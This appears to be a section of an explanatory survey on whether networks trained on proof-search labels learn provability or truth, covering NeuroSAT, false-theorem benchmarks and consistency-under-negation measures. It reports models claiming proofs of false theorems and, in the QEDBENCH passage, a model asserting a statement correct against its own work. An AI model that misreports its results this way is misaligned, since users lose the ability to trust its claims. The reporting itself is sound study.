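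The provability scores of a sentence and its negation need not sum to 1. If each score is the probability that PA proves that statement, their sum is 1 minus the probability that PA proves neither. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.1 leave a 0.3 chance that the sentence is independent of PA. If the scores are for provability within the budget, the remaining probability is the chance that the search fails.

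The probabilities that a statement and its negation are true sum to 1, but the probabilities that each will be proved can sum to much less. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, the model settled 9 of the 87 conjectures that remained after the researchers excluded unsuitable ones. For that attempt, accurate probabilities of proving a conjecture and proving its negation should therefore sum to about 0.10 on average.

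The model's own forecasts of success averaged 0.617. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. Even when the researchers asked directly about success within a limited attempt, the forecasts were useful only for ranking conjectures. About 71% of the time, a conjecture that the model settled had a higher forecast than one that it failed to settle.

### Networks trained on satisfiability

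The clearest example of a network learning more than its labels contain comes from propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no quantifiers. A formula is satisfiable if some way of setting its variables to true or false makes it true. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained a network called NeuroSAT only to classify formulas as satisfiable or not. According to *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024), the training set had millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

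NeuroSAT's training labels did not include solutions, but researchers could read solutions from its internal state. It also solved larger and harder problems than those in training when it ran for more steps. After training only on random formulas, it could solve formulas that encoded other problems, such as colouring a small graph.

This behaviour resembles a search for evidence with an adjustable limit. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nothing comparably simple proves that a formula is unsatisfiable. The result therefore supports the idea that a network can learn a search procedure from yes-or-no labels, but not that it can learn to tell whether a statement is true when the search fails.

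The architecture helped determine what the network learned. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) describes how NeuroSAT exchanges information between every variable and its negation at each step. The designers built in this symmetry, so the network did not have to learn it from the labels.

Later work examined the method and moved away from these labels:

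- *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) trains a network by penalising proposed assignments that violate the formula, which requires no labels.
- *G4SATBench* (2023) found that training without labels gave better solutions for most of its networks. NeuroSAT transferred well from some types of easy formula but poorly from those based on particular graph problems.
- *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) found that trained networks behave much like two known approximation methods.

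*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) reports that BERT, an early language model, classified logic problems accurately when they came from the same distribution as its training set, but failed on problems from other distributions. It had learned statistical features of the problems instead of the reasoning. Such features are hard to remove because they come from logic itself. For example, adding premises can never make a provable conclusion unprovable, so problems with more premises are more likely to have the label "provable".

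NeuroSAT and BERT both learned from one-bit labels but generalised differently, which is consistent with the underdetermination argument. Their architectures and training problems both differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Neither experiment included independent sentences, because both used propositional formulas, which a computer can always settle given enough time.

### Tests with false theorems

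Researchers often test language models by asking them to prove something false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) changed problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 504 plausible but false theorems, had an expert check them, and asked ten models to prove them. GPT-5 claimed a proof for 29.0% of the theorems and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.2%.

Some models were more likely to accept a false theorem when they could not solve the original problem. For problems that required proofs, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it had solved the original and 47.7% when it had not. The difference was much smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which accepted 42.4% and 43.2%, respectively.

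*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test based on 87 false claims adapted from recent research papers. A model passed if it identified the claim as false or reported that it could not prove it. In results from May 2026, GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the claims, GPT-5.4 on 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. The score does not distinguish between these two answers, so a model that always reported that it could not prove the claim would pass every time.

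Both tests measure what a model writes when someone asks it for a proof, which may differ from the probability it would give the statement. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), an expert grader found that OpenAI's o3-deep-research had written that a statement was correct even though its own work showed the statement was wrong. A builder should therefore ask the model for the statement's probability without suggesting which answer is expected, and do the same for the negation.

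### Tests of true, false and neither

Several experiments include a third category, but none uses it for sentences independent of a base theory. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) created unsolvable questions by inserting contradictions into valid chains of reasoning. They report that language models often confuse these questions with ones that are merely too hard for them. An independent sentence does not contradict its axioms, so a model that succeeds on this test might not recognize independence.

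Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 16 language models. The statements were about cities, drugs and word meanings, and those labelled "neither" used invented names. The internal signals for true and false were not opposites, and the "neither" statements had a separate signal. That signal could reflect unfamiliar names, so the result does not show that a model would recognise an independent sentence made of familiar symbols.

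Questions about whether programs stop come closer to undecidability. *CWM* (2025) reports that two language models, CWM and Qwen3, were right about 94% of the time on programs from collections used to test verification software. Those programs already had labels, so the score is weak evidence of how the models would do on programs that no one can settle. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) usefully requires a model that predicts a program can run forever to also describe how, in a form that software can check. This separates a justified answer from a lucky guess, but it again favours programs for which someone can find evidence.

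No published experiment appears to train a network on labels from a base theory and then test it on independent sentences and their negations. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026), a small study, found that a language model did not claim to have solved the study's only open problem, but an open problem is not necessarily independent.

### Measuring consistency under negation

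Measurements outside mathematics show that a low sum can have causes other than unprovability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items about everyday language and medical research, each with three possible labels. For each label, they asked separately for the probability that it applied and the probability that it did not, which gave 480 pairs.

One study compared Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, it used both the probability the model assigned to "yes" as the next word and a probability the model wrote out.

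| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen, probability of the next word | 0.293 | 41.7% |

With the next-word method, Qwen's two probabilities summed to about 0.74 on average, and it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Exactly one label applied to each item, so independence cannot explain why the sum fell short of 1. In a mathematical test, a builder should therefore measure the sum on settled sentences too. A sum close to 1 for those sentences and well below 1 for independent ones of similar length and form would be evidence that the probabilities track provability.

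*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) explains that such failures are possible because a model answers separate questions in separate contexts, and nothing forces its answers to agree. The paper also distinguishes this kind of consistency from calibration. A predictor that outputs 0.9 for every false sentence and 0.1 for every true one is perfectly consistent under negation but badly calibrated.

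### Whether simplicity favours truth

If training favours simple functions, a network might seem more likely to learn truth than provability within the budget, because truth has a simpler definition. The definition of truth needs only the basic calculations and a rule for each of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every". The definition of provability within the budget must also specify the axioms, the search method and the time limit.

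Truth in arithmetic has a short definition, but no program computes it, so a network can learn only an approximation, which may be complicated. Provability has the same gap between definition and computation. *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026) encodes the search for proofs in a theory as one fixed arithmetic expression. Given the right number, the expression produces any theorem of the theory, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds how large that number can be. Provability within the budget, by contrast, is computable by definition.

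The labels can also outweigh a preference for simplicity. In the earlier collection of 600 true and 400 false sentences, the search proves 300 of the true ones and the builder labels everything else 0. A predictor that knew only which sentences were true would do best by outputting 0.5 for the true ones and 0 for the false ones, with a log loss of one bit per true sentence, or 600 bits per 1,000 sentences. A predictor that reproduced the search would have no loss. If we add the length of each predictor's description to its loss, the one that reproduced the search would score better after about 17,000 sentences, even if its description were 10,000 bits longer.

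The argument that a network learns truth rather than provability is stronger when the builder drops unsettled sentences from the training set. If a sentence and its negation both remain, they have opposite labels, so the simple rule "negation reverses the answer" fits every such pair. Provability within the budget also fits these pairs, but it gives both sentences a 0 when the search fails, and the training set contains no pair labeled that way. A network could therefore plausibly learn the simple rule and apply it to independent sentences.

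Learning to give a sentence and its negation outputs that sum to 1 would still not amount to learning truth. A network could follow that rule and output 0 for "PA is consistent" and 1 for its negation, in line with a completion of PA that contains false sentences. Simplicity may favour outputs that sum to 1, but the network would need something else, such as a resemblance to settled cases, to choose the right sentence of the two. So when unsettled sentences are labelled false, the network is more likely to learn provability within the budget, or an approximation that takes less computation. When the builder drops unsettled sentences from the training data, what the network learns about them remains an open question.

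### What consistency penalties can and cannot fix

A builder can add a penalty to the training loss whenever the outputs for a sentence and its negation do not sum to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives a formula that would serve. If the outputs are p and r, the penalty is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) )

This is the profit a trader could guarantee by correcting the two forecasts in a market that pays by log loss. It is 0 when p + r = 1, about 0.10 for outputs of 0.7 and 0.6, and about 3.2 when both outputs are 0.01.

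Like the earlier penalty for "A or B", this one needs no labels. It can correct a network that rejects both a statement and its negation because of their wording.

A penalty for outputs that don't sum to 1 on a sentence and its negation cannot teach the network which of the two is true. For the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and the negation of that statement, the penalty is zero whether the outputs are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. If a network has learned to predict provability and outputs 0.01 for both, the penalty pushes both outputs up equally, towards 0.5.

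The corrected values can also be misleading. The earlier conjecture has a 60% chance of being true, a 6% chance of being proved within ten years and a 16% chance of being refuted. If a network outputs 0.06 and 0.16, the trader behind the formula would change these to about 0.37 and 0.63. They now sum to 1, but the first value should be 0.60.

Penalties for breaking other logical rules, such as the rule that a sentence can't be more probable than anything it implies, narrow the possibilities further, but the network's outputs could still match a mixture of completions that contain false sentences.

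A penalty also removes evidence of whether the network has learned to score provability or truth. Outputs of 0.01 for both an independent sentence and its negation suggest provability, but outputs of 0.5 for both could come from a penalised provability score or from ordinary uncertainty about truth. A builder who wants to distinguish these should also train a copy of the network without the penalty and measure the sum of its outputs for each such pair.
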